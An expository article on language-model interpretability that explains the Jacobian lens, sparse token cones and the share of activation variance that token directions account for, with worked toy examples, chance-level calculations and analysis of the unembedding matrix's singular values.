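# How much of a language model's activation space token directions account for, and what single-token readings miss

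## Token directions, lenses and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Between input and output, the model works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers without labels. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. One popular technique takes a vector from the middle of the network and ranks vocabulary tokens by how strongly the vector points towards them, which gives a list that a person can read at a glance. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The prompt ends with "the animal that spins webs has", and about two-thirds of the way through the network the top word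 is *spiders*, which does not appear in the prompt.

A word at the top of such a list need not account for much of the vector. The vector can point slightly towards *spiders* and mostly in directions that don't correspond to any token. Measurements from 2026 suggest that this is the normal case, even though the small part that lies along token directions has large effects on the model's output. The main measurements come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The paper came out on 6 July 2026 with Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models*.

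### The residual stream and the output matrix

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps one vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

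where $h_l$ is the vector that arrives at layer $l$ and $F_l(h_l)$ is whatever that layer adds. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and part from a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one position is an *activation*.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into token scores. It first normalises the vector, rescaling it to a standard size and multiplying each entry by a learned gain. It then multiplies the result by a fixed *output matrix* $W_U$ (the unembedding), which has one row per vocabulary token. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the normalised vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Among rows of equal length, the one closest in direction to the vector gives the highest score. The softmax function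 then converts the scores into probabilities. At the end of the network, each token therefore has a direction, given by its row, and a vector "points towards" a token when it lies close to that direction.

Earlier activations carry much information besides the next token, such as the part of speech of the current word or the length of the current line. Researchers mostly assume that a model stores each such concept as a direction, so that adding the direction to an activation strengthens the concept and subtracting it weakens the concept. This assumption holds approximately in many experiments.

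Language models seem to represent many more concepts than their activation spaces have dimensions, and the usual explanation is superposition. A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular ones. If the model uses only a few at a time, the overlaps between them cause little interference. On this account, an activation is a *sparse* sum of a few directions from a very large set.

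Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover that stock. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is called an *SAE feature*. According to *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), SAEs share their mathematical basis with sparse coding, an older technique. Sparse coding typically solves an optimisation problem for every input, whereas an SAE learns a fast encoder and may lose some sparsity as a result. An SAE's dictionary isn't tied to the vocabulary, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature means. Lenses start from the tokens instead.

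### Three lenses

A lens is a recipe for getting token scores out of an activation from an earlier layer. The *logit lens*, which a pseudonymous blogger published in 2020, applies the output matrix directly:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l)$$

The final vector equals $h_l$ plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero. For the result to make sense, a direction has to mean roughly the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. This is partly true because layers only add to the stream, and it is more true late in the network. But Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of activations differ more between layers that are farther apart, often with a sharp change at the final layer.

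Their *tuned lens* of 2023 corrects for the drift with a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Anything in the activation that helps predict the output improves this match, whether or not the later layers use it. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues object that the training objective is correlational; they wanted a causal one.

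Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, gets its matrix from derivatives instead. Suppose someone nudges the activation at layer $l$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount. The nudge travels through the remaining layers, and through attention to later positions as well, and it shifts the final vector at position $t$ and at positions $t'$ after it. For a small enough nudge the shift is a linear function of the nudge. The matrix of that function is the Jacobian, a table of partial derivatives. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to call for, so Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over about 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

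$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]$$

The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, the lens sends it through this matrix and then through the model's usual output steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the ranking is the logit lens's again.

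The implementation departs from the formula in a few places. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model used for most of the paper's results, the default lens takes its derivatives at the penultimate layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. The paper's pseudocode also sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. If the average gives every pair of positions equal weight and all sequences have the same length $T$, the two results differ only by the constant factor $(T+1)/2$, which is 64.5 for the 128-token prompts used here. This factor does not change any direction, and normalisation removes it from the readout.

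Fitting the lens does not require access to Anthropic's models. *jspace-lenses*, a third-party upload, has matrices for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 entries, so each layer's matrix holds nearly 17 million numbers. Anthropic's pseudocode computes the matrices with one backward pass per output dimension, while the upload uses a randomised estimate that takes less compute.

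Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian "has no reason to behave like any of its elements". For example, if a change to an activation pushes the output strongly one way in half of all contexts and equally strongly the opposite way in the other half, each Jacobian shows a large effect but the average shows none. In four open models, they show that the average Jacobian's singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors) differ from those of individual Jacobians. By their analysis, a direction remains strong in the average if its effect on the output is large, similar across later positions, and consistent across contexts. A J-lens reading therefore lists the words that an activation tends to promote across contexts in general, and does not predict what the activation will do in a particular prompt.

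### Token directions and the coordinate swap

The J-lens also assigns each token a direction at each layer. Leave the normalisation aside for a moment and let $w_q$ be the output matrix's row for token $q$. The token's score is then

$$w_q \cdot (J_l h_l) = (J_l^{\top} w_q) \cdot h_l$$

which is the inner product of the activation with the vector $v_q = J_l^{\top} w_q$. These vectors are the rows of the matrix $W_U J_l$, and they are the J-lens's *token directions*. For the logit lens the token directions are just the rows of $W_U$, the same at every layer. The learned gain in the final normalisation complicates this slightly. *J-Comm* (2026), a paper on communication between language-model agents, multiplies the gain into $w_q$ first and then scales each direction to length 1. The same paper mentions that the directions are generally not perpendicular to one another.

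A two-dimensional example with three tokens shows the difference this makes. The token directions are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 1). The inner products are 3 for A, 2.6 for C and 1 for B, so a ranked readout lists the tokens in that order. Most of C's score (1.8 of the 2.6) comes from the activation's component along A, because C points partly in A's direction.

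Interventions have to deal with the same overlap. To test whether a model uses a token direction, Gurnee and colleagues perform a *coordinate swap*. They set two token directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The two entries of $c$ are the amounts of the two directions that together come closest to the activation. Then they exchange the amounts:

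$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$ and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to both directions unchanged. In the toy case, (3, 1) is 2.25 times direction A plus 1.25 times direction C, and the swap changes it to 1.25 times A plus 2.25 times C, or (2.6, 1.8). On a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping *spider* for *ant* changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

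### Why the share needs a limit on tokens

Without some further condition, token directions account for all of any activation. Vocabularies have more tokens than residual streams have dimensions. The largest GPT-2 model, from 2019, has 50,257 tokens and 1,600 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens directions typically span the whole residual stream, which means that some weighted sum of them reproduces any vector, including a random one. We would therefore learn nothing about the model from a figure of 100 per cent. The weighted sum is also not unique. For example, the toy activation is 2.25 of A plus 1.25 of C, but it is equally 3 of A plus 1 of B.

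The definition therefore caps the number of tokens. A *sparse token cone* is the set of all sums of the directions of at most $k$ chosen tokens, with no negative weights. With one token it is a ray from the origin, and with two it is a wedge. *J-space* at a given layer is the union of these cones over every choice of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues usually keep $k$ at 25 or below because about 25 directions seemed to be meaningfully active at once, though they concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. An activation's *token part* is the point in J-space closest to it, and its *remainder* is the activation minus the token part.

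J-space is not a linear space, because the sum of two of its points may need as many as $2k$ tokens, which would put it outside J-space. Its size therefore can't be given as a percentage of the model's dimensions, and it makes more sense to compare lengths. At the closest point of a cone, the remainder is perpendicular to the token part, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the activation. The *share of variance* is the token part's squared length divided by that total. With $k = 1$, the toy activation (3, 1) has the token part (3, 0) and the remainder (0, 1), so the share is 9/10. With $k = 2$ the share is already 1, because two tokens are enough for two dimensions. With 25 tokens and several thousand dimensions, the share can be much lower, and the measured shares are small.

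The ban on negative weights fits the idea that a concept is either absent or present to some degree, and SAEs normally have the same restriction. The ban can change the result greatly. For the activation (−3, 1), the nearest point without negative weights is (0, 1), a share of 1/10, and using more tokens does not help. If negative weights are allowed, −3 of A alone gives 9/10.

The Anthropic paper is inconsistent on this point. The formulas in its appendix use orthogonal projection onto linear spans, which permits negative weights, but the surrounding text describes non-negative sums. A span contains the corresponding cone, so for a given $k$ the appendix's formula gives a share at least as large as the cones do. The paper's decompositions use non-negative weights, so its numbers match the cone definition. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which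 applies the J-lens to a different question, also uses non-negative weights.

### Finding the token part

Checking every cone is infeasible, because with GPT-2's vocabulary and $k = 25$ there are about $10^{92}$ sets of tokens to try. Signal processing has long had the same problem. *Gradient Pursuits* (Blumensath and Davies, 2008) starts from the fact that when a dictionary has more vectors than dimensions, infinitely many weightings reproduce a given signal. Finding the one with the fewest non-zero entries is NP-hard, and nobody has an efficient method that works in general, so people settle for a greedy search, which picks one dictionary entry at a time.

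Gurnee and colleagues use the greedy method that Blumensath and Davies proposed, *gradient pursuit*. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* sets out a version with non-negative weights. In terms of token directions it runs as follows:

1. Begin with no tokens, so that the remainder is the whole activation.
2. Take the inner product of every token direction with the remainder, and add the token with the highest value to the chosen set.
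3. Move the weights of all chosen tokens one step in the direction that reduces the error fastest, with the step length that reduces it most.
4. Set any negative weight to zero, recompute the remainder, and go back to step 2 until $k$ rounds are over.

The original algorithm allows negative weights, so it picks the entry whose inner product is largest in absolute value. Matching pursuit, a simpler related algorithm, doesn't adjust the weights of earlier picks, which leaves avoidable error when directions overlap. Orthogonal matching pursuit solves for the best weights on all chosen entries in every round, which takes more compute. The single step in gradient pursuit approximates that solution with less compute. Because the step is approximate, the search may pick the same token twice and end up with fewer than $k$ distinct tokens.

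On the toy activation (3, 1), the first round picks A with weight 3, which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). B scores 1 on this remainder and C scores 0.8, so the second round picks B. The search therefore selects A and B, whereas the two highest entries in the ranked readout were A and C. Gurnee and colleagues also find that decomposition gives a less redundant set of concepts than taking the top of the ranking, and they use decomposition whenever they measure shares of variance.

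A greedy search may miss the closest cone, in which case it leaves a longer remainder than the best choice of $k$ tokens would. The share it explains is therefore a lower bound on what the best choice would explain, and a measured share could in principle be small partly because of the search.

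## Why most of a vector can lie outside every sparse token cone

The token part of a vector may still matter when it accounts for only a few per cent of the variance, and a remainder of more than 90 per cent doesn't necessarily contain anything that words can't express. Both points follow from geometry, as small worked examples show.

### Shares of variance and shares of length

The share of variance compares squared lengths. It gets its name because the total variance of a set of points is their average squared distance from the mean. Gurnee and colleagues report that the token part of concept vectors has about 6.5 per cent of the variance, where a *concept vector* is the mean activation for prompts about one concept minus the mean for prompts about others. If a vector of length 1 has that share, its token part has length √0.065, or about 0.25, and the remainder has length √0.935, or about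 0.97. The two lengths add up to more than 1 because only their squares have to add up to 1.

The output of a linear operation scales with a vector's length, not its squared length. Although the token part accounts for only about a fifteenth of the squared length, a later layer that reads along its direction gets about a quarter of the signal it would get if the whole vector pointed that way. The smaller the share, the larger the factor by which it understates the signal. A share of 25 per cent corresponds to half the length, and a share of 1 per cent to a tenth.

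In experiments that inject the two parts separately, Gurnee and colleagues rescale every injected vector to the same length before comparing effects. When the token part's share is 6.5 per cent, this rescaling multiplies the token part by 3.9 and the remainder by only 1.03.

### What random directions would explain

Even if the vector had nothing to do with tokens, a search through a large enough vocabulary would still find some token directions that happen to lie near it, so the share of the vector they account for would not be zero.

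Let $x$ be a random vector of length 1 in $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, and let $N = 100{,}000$ random directions stand in for the vocabulary. The cosine between $x$ and any one of these directions is approximately $Z/\sqrt{d}$, where $Z$ is standard normal, so its standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{d} = 1/64$. A single direction explains a share $Z^2/d$ of the squared length of $x$, which averages 1/4,096, or about 0.02 per cent.

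The search doesn't take an average direction, however. It takes the best 25 of 100,000, which are the top 0.025 per cent, and for a normal variable this means $Z$ above 3.48. The mean of $Z^2$ above a threshold $z$ is $1 + z\varphi(z)/Q(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $Q(z)$ is the probability of exceeding $z$. At 3.48 this comes to 14.0. If the chosen directions are roughly perpendicular to one another, their shares add:

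$$s \approx \frac{k}{d}\left(1 + \frac{z\,\varphi(z)}{Q(z)}\right), \qquad Q(z) = \frac{k}{N}$$

With $k = 25$ the result is 25 × 14.0 / 4,096, or 8.5 per cent.

This figure counts a little of the vector twice, because all 25 chosen directions lean towards $x$ and therefore slightly towards each other. Dividing by $1 + s$ corrects for this and gives 7.9 per cent. A greedy search raises the share slightly, because it ranks the directions again after each pick and finds slightly better ones than the original top 25. A fair estimate is roughly 8 to 9 per cent.

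The formula gives these chance levels for other settings, again with 100,000 directions and before the correction for overlap:

| Tokens allowed | 2,304 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions | 8,192 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 10.3% | 5.8% | 2.9% |
| 25 | 15.2% | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Doubling the width halves the chance level. Allowing more tokens raises it a little less than proportionally, because each additional token is a worse match than the last. Vocabulary size matters much less. With 4,096 dimensions and 25 tokens, increasing the number of directions from 50,000 to 250,000 raises the chance level from 7.7 to 9.6 per cent.

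A raw share therefore means little without a random control. Gurnee and colleagues allow 16 tokens for each of their concept vectors but report no control for the share those tokens explain. At a width of 4,096, chance would give nearly 6 per cent. The width of Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out its chance level. For whole activations, the same paper does subtract the share that an equally large set of random directions explains, and it calls the remainder the *excess share*.

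A control based on this calculation can be too easy to beat, because the calculation assumes that vectors and token directions spread evenly over all dimensions. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and real token directions cluster. If both concentrate in the same few hundred dimensions, chance matches improve because there are effectively fewer dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues use a stricter control in a different analysis, of attention heads. They apply one random rotation to the entire set of J-lens directions, which keeps every angle between tokens and destroys only their relation to the model. The same control would also suit measurements of shares of variance.

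*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tests whether J-space records which entity fills which role. At layer 18 of Gemma 3 12B, simple classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.323 from the J-space component of activations and 0.322 from a matched random subspace. When the strength of regularisation was varied, accuracy rose to 0.645 at best from J-space and to between 0.678 and 0.724 from the random subspace. Without the random subspace for comparison, the J-space results would have looked like evidence that J-space specifically records roles. These accuracies measure information, not variance.

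A share near the chance level doesn't prove that the tokens are irrelevant either, because the total share doesn't distinguish one strong match from 25 weak ones. A single token direction with a cosine of 0.2 explains 4 per cent, less than half of what 25 random directions explain together, yet such a match is practically impossible by chance. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard tail bound for random directions, which says that the probability that any of $N$ directions has a cosine beyond $\mu$ with a given vector is at most $2N e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. For a cosine of 0.2 in 4,096 dimensions, this is less than one in $10^{30}$.

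### Reading directions and writing directions

Even when a vector represents only one concept and that concept has its own token, the share of the vector inside a sparse token cone can be tiny, because a lens direction and a concept vector capture different things.

A J-lens direction is a gradient. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that averaging preserves this property, so the averaged vector for a token is, to first order, the direction that most raises the token's score across contexts per unit of length. A concept vector records what the model writes into the residual stream when the concept is present, and this need not point in the direction that has the most effect per unit of length.

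In a simple example, activations have two entries that vary independently. The first has variance 100, for reasons unrelated to the concept, and the second has variance 1, so the covariance matrix is diag(100, 1). When the concept is present, the average activation moves by (10, 1), which is the concept vector. The first entry moves ten times as far as the second, but each moves by one of its own standard deviations, so they are equally good evidence for the concept.

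The best linear readout must give less weight to the noisy entry. Its weights are the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}10\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Activations with and without the concept differ by 1.41 standard deviations along this direction, but by only 1.01 along the concept vector, because the concept vector's direction includes nearly all of the noise.

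The cosine between the readout (0.1, 1) and the concept vector (10, 1) is 2 divided by the product of their lengths, 10.1, which is 0.20. If the readout is the concept's token direction, the token part of the concept vector is (0.20, 1.98) and the remainder is (9.80, −0.98). The token part accounts for 4 per cent of the vector's squared length. The other 96 per cent is the rest of what the model writes for this concept, not a second concept or something unnamed.

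The remainder also has no effect on the readout, since 0.1 × 9.80 and −0.98 cancel. Likewise, in any exact decomposition, the remainder is perpendicular to every token direction with a positive weight in the token part, so to first order, and ignoring normalisation, it cannot change those tokens' average scores. If a small token part has a large effect on whether the model says the word, that is therefore partly a result of how the decomposition is constructed. Experiments can still give unexpected results, because they make large changes that pass through non-linear layers.

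Whitening removes the mismatch by rescaling activations so that every direction has equal variance. In the example, it divides the first entry by 10, so the concept vector becomes (1, 1). The readout in the new coordinates is also (1, 1), and the share rises from 4 to 100 per cent. The share therefore depends on the coordinate system, and ordinary residual-stream coordinates give most weight to the directions with the most variance.

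Is a J-lens direction really like the readout in this example? Gurnee and colleagues point to Stein's lemma, which covers the average gradient of a smooth function $g$ when its input $x$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x - \mu)]$$

Let $g$ be the probability that the model says a certain word. The expectation on the right is then the word's overall probability times the difference between the average activation when the model says it and the average overall. The average gradient comes out as the inverse covariance times a mean difference, exactly as above. (Gurnee and colleagues use this to build directions for words of several tokens.)

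The lemma's conditions fail in real models, as the paper concedes, because activations aren't normally distributed and the next word depends on more than one activation. Ostrow and colleagues make the same objection to another analysis that relies on the lemma, and they stress that hidden states have heavy tails, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The lemma makes the mismatch plausible for J-lens directions but doesn't give its size.

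Garg and colleagues model an activation as a sum $z_1a_1 + \dots + z_ma_m$, where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its representation vector. A linear readout estimates $z_i$ by taking the inner product of the activation with a probe vector $b_i$. The estimate is accurate if $b_i \cdot a_i$ is close to 1 and $b_i$ is nearly perpendicular to every other feature's representation vector. These conditions don't require $b_i$ to point along $a_i$. Garg and colleagues prove by construction that the two can be nearly perpendicular for every feature while the readout still recovers every strength to within a fixed error.

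The result requires that the activation is exactly linear in the features, at most $k$ features are active at a time, their strengths lie between −1 and 1, and the number of dimensions grows like $k^2 \log m$. It is an existence proof, so it shows that such an arrangement is possible but not that training produces it.

The construction starts from nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$, $a^*$ and $b^*$, and sets

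$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*$$

All representation vectors share a component along $a^*$, and all probes share one along $b^*$. The cosine between $a_i$ and $b_i$ is about $1/(1+\lambda^2)$, or 0.04 for $\lambda = 5$. A concept vector would be less extreme, because subtracting the mean for other concepts cancels the shared component along $a^*$, leaving roughly $c_i$. The cosine between $c_i$ and $b_i$ is $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, or 0.20 for $\lambda = 5$, which again gives a share of 4 per cent.

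A feature's representation and probe vectors can point in very different directions when they are long. Garg and colleagues also show that if no representation or probe vector is longer than $\gamma$ and the readout error is at most $\epsilon$, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least $(1-\epsilon)/\gamma^2$. If the lengths are at most 1 and the error is small, the two vectors nearly coincide. With $\lambda = 5$, they have length 5.1, which allows a much smaller cosine. Sparse autoencoders learn different weights for detecting a feature and for writing it back, which the paper mentions as a sign that real models have some mismatch.

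In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that tokens and features are much more closely tied. According to their main theorem, if a model reads out a feature linearly, the relevant part of the activation must lie in the same subspace in every context. They derive from this that a token's hidden state gives the direction of its feature, so that feeding "France" to the model yields the France direction.

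The last step is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the subspace has one dimension and, in effect, that the token's hidden state contains only the feature. But the same paper writes the activation in any context as a multiple of the feature direction plus a perpendicular remainder that carries all other features, and the theorem sets no limit on the remainder's length. The paper's evidence is about relative alignment. In 86 to 98 per cent of Llama 3 8B's attention heads, depending on the dataset, a class's token was closer to examples of its own class than to examples of others. A token with a cosine of 0.2 with the right class and 0.1 with the wrong ones would pass this test, so the result is compatible with token directions accounting for only a small share of each activation.

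### Variance the average Jacobian ignores

The J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the output, which can be large or small regardless of how much activations vary along them. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. Nudges along the first axis always have the same effect on the output, while the effects of nudges along the second average to zero, so all token directions lie along the first. The variance along each axis can be anything. If it is 0.07 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the token directions cover 6.5 per cent of the total variance. Swapping the two values raises this to 93.5 per cent.

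If the token directions didn't span the residual stream, no number of tokens could rebuild a vector outside their span. In real models, J-lens directions typically do span it, but the lens has a milder version of this problem. Each token direction is a weighted sum of the average Jacobian's input directions, with the singular values among the weights. An input direction with a small singular value contributes little to any token's direction, so rebuilding a vector that lies mostly along such directions takes many tokens.

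However, Ostrow and colleagues found that the directions of greatest variance affected the final layer more than random directions did in four open models. In Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, their effects matched those of the leading J-lens directions from about the fifth direction onwards.

### Associated facts and context

A concept vector also rarely represents only one thing. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, uses the basketball player Michael Jordan as an example. When the model reads "Jordan" after "Michael", its feed-forward layers retrieve facts about him, such as basketball and Chicago, and add them to the residual stream at that position. This happens before the text shows whether his sport will be relevant. A vector averaged over prompts about Jordan therefore contains all of these facts.

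To collect a concept vector, Gurnee and colleagues record the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtract the mean activation for 100 other concepts. This removes what the prompts have in common, such as the wording of the request, but keeps whatever distinguishes one prompt from the others, which may include the form of the concept's name or the kind of answer the model is preparing.

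Named facts associated with a concept are unlikely to explain a low token share on their own unless there are hundreds of them at similar strength, because the token part can include some of them. With 16 tokens, it can include both *basketball* and *Chicago*. If a concept vector were the sum of $n$ perpendicular pieces of equal length, each lying exactly along some token's direction, 16 tokens would cover 16/$n$ of the variance. A share of 6.5 per cent would then require about 250 pieces.

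Content that no token direction matches is a better candidate. Some features have no corresponding word. The review also suggests that if only one circuit reads a fact that another circuit writes, the two may use a direction of their own for it instead of the one the rest of the model shares. *Basketball* could then be present in the activation twice, and a reading along the token direction would detect only one copy.

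### Error in the averaged Jacobian

The token directions, treated so far as exact, are estimated from a finite sample of prompts. Gurnee and colleagues report that Jacobians from individual samples are sometimes so heavy-tailed that the method of averaging matters. Some of their lens readings make no sense to a human reader, and they don't know whether noise in the average is the cause. The commissioned review calls the average Jacobian crude and predicts noisy directions even for concepts that have a token.

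Suppose the measured direction is the true one plus a perpendicular error $r$ times as long. For a vector that lies exactly along the true direction, the error cuts the share from 1 to $1/(1+r^2)$. An error as long as the true direction tilts the measured direction by 45 degrees and halves the share. Error alone would have to tilt it by 75 degrees to cut the share to 6.5 per cent.

Sampling noise this large would be hard to reconcile with how little the lens's results change as prompts are added. If the errors from different prompts are independent and not too heavy-tailed, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so 1,000 prompts give a tenth of the error that 10 do. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens from 10 prompts already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at recovering intermediate concepts, and that more data brought only modest gains. The review's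 replication on Qwen 3.6 27B used 25 prompts. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens, and going from 30 sequences to 150 left the results essentially unchanged. All of these tests measure rankings or the effects of interventions. A direction could tilt considerably without changing the top of a ranking, so these tests limit the noise only loosely.

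More prompts don't remove every error. If context-specific effects don't cancel, the average keeps a leftover however many prompts go into it. Ostrow and colleagues use a standard theorem to bound the tilt. Let $e$ be the size of the leftover, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the singular values of the leading directions that contexts share and the next value down. The angle $\theta$ by which the leading directions can turn satisfies

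$$\sin\theta \le \frac{e}{\Delta - e}$$

when $\Delta$ is larger than $e$. For $e = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.5$ the angle is at most 14 degrees, which would cost a perfectly aligned vector about 6 per cent of its share. For $\Delta = 0.2$ the right-hand side is 1, and the bound allows any angle. It also applies to the leading directions as a group and not to single tokens.

### Which explanations have proofs

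The relation between lengths and squared lengths is elementary geometry. The chance level follows from probability theory if the vectors and directions are random. The results on probe vectors and on the average Jacobian are also theorems, but they only show what can happen and don't give numbers for a trained model.

Four explanations for the missing variance remain candidates, and no published study has divided it among them:

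- *Reading and writing directions differ.* This includes the case where the lens favours directions with little variance. Measuring shares before and after whitening would test for it: if this is the main cause, whitening should raise the share well above its new chance level.
- *Concept vectors include other facts and context.* Averaging over prompts with different wordings and different questions would cancel more of the context, and the share should rise.
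- *Some content has no single-token name.* Adding directions for longer words and phrases to the vocabulary should then increase the share by more than adding the same number of random directions does.
- *The token directions contain errors.* Fitting two lenses on separate halves of the prompts would expose the sampling part. If each half's error is $r$ times as long as the true direction and the errors are independent, the cosine between the two versions of a token's direction is $1/(1+r^2)$, the same factor by which the error cuts the share. The comparison would miss any leftover that both halves have in common.

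The causes may also compound. If three of them each reduced the share to 40 per cent of what it would otherwise be, and their effects multiplied, 6.4 per cent would remain, and no single cause would be responsible for most of the loss.

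## How evenly the output matrix reads the residual stream

The shares discussed so far depend on a limit on the number of tokens. We can also measure, without such a limit, how strongly each direction of the residual stream affects the token scores. At the end of the network, this depends only on the output matrix and the learned gain before it, so we can compute it from the model's weights without running the model.

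### Amplification factors

The *singular value decomposition* writes the output matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^{\top}$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream. A unit step along $v_i$ changes the token scores by $\sigma_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is a unit vector with one entry per token and the *singular value* $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. At full rank, every step changes some score, but a singular value of 0.5 counts towards the rank as much as one of 50.

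Suppose there are only three tokens, *cup*, *glass* and *Tuesday*, and two directions with the factors 50 and 0.5. The first direction has the pattern (1, 1, −2)/√6, so a unit step along it raises the scores of *cup* and *glass* by 20.4 each and lowers that of *Tuesday* by 40.8. The second has the pattern (1, −1, 0)/√2, so a unit step raises *cup* and lowers *glass* by 0.35 each. The second step moves the scores a hundred times less. But if *Tuesday* already has a probability of effectively zero and the other two are equally likely, the first step leaves the probabilities unchanged, while the second shifts *cup* and *glass* from 50:50 to 67:33.

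Real output matrices are less lopsided. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that the output matrix of Meta's LLaMA-2 13B has one very large singular value, whose direction mostly tracks how common a token is. The other singular values fall off only at the very end. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) measured the weakest 5 per cent of directions in ten open models. Their mean squared singular value was 31 to 41 per cent of the average over all directions, so they are weak but far from negligible.

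Some models also have a few directions with singular values close to zero. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Small's singular values drop sharply at about the 755th of 768. Researchers call such directions an effective null space but disagree on where it begins. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) include 40 of GPT-2 Small's directions in the null space, or 5.2 per cent, and 2.34 per cent of the directions in four other models.

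### Removing the weakest directions

Xu tested whether the weakest directions matter less for predictions in seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. For each model, Xu multiplied the learned gain into the output matrix and subtracted the average over the vocabulary. The subtraction changes every token's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. Xu then sorted the matrix's directions by singular value into twenty equal bands. For each of 1,024 web documents, Xu took the final vector at the 128th token and replaced its component in the weakest band with the average component from 512 other documents. As a control, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces with as many directions as the band, and rescaled each change to the same length.

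In every model, the replacement in the weakest band moved the scores less than the random replacements did, with the squared length of the score change 9 to 29 per cent as large. Yet it changed which token was most probable in 25 to 48 per cent of documents, compared with 10 to 29 per cent for the random replacements. It also raised the loss by 0.17 to 1.23 nats on average. An increase of one nat means that the probability the model gives the actual next token is divided by 2.7.

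The two results are compatible because they weight tokens differently. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in token $t$'s score, $p_t$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The squared length $D$ of the score change (ignoring any shift common to all tokens) and the approximate change in the prediction $F$ are then

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2$$

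$D$ and $F$ both add up the same squared differences over pairs of tokens. $D$ counts every pair equally, and Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 8.2 billion pairs, nearly all of which include a token that has almost no chance of coming next. $F$ weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so only the few plausible tokens count much. A direction has a small singular value if the vocabulary as a whole differs little along it, but the two leading candidates may still differ along it, as *cup* and *glass* do in the toy case.

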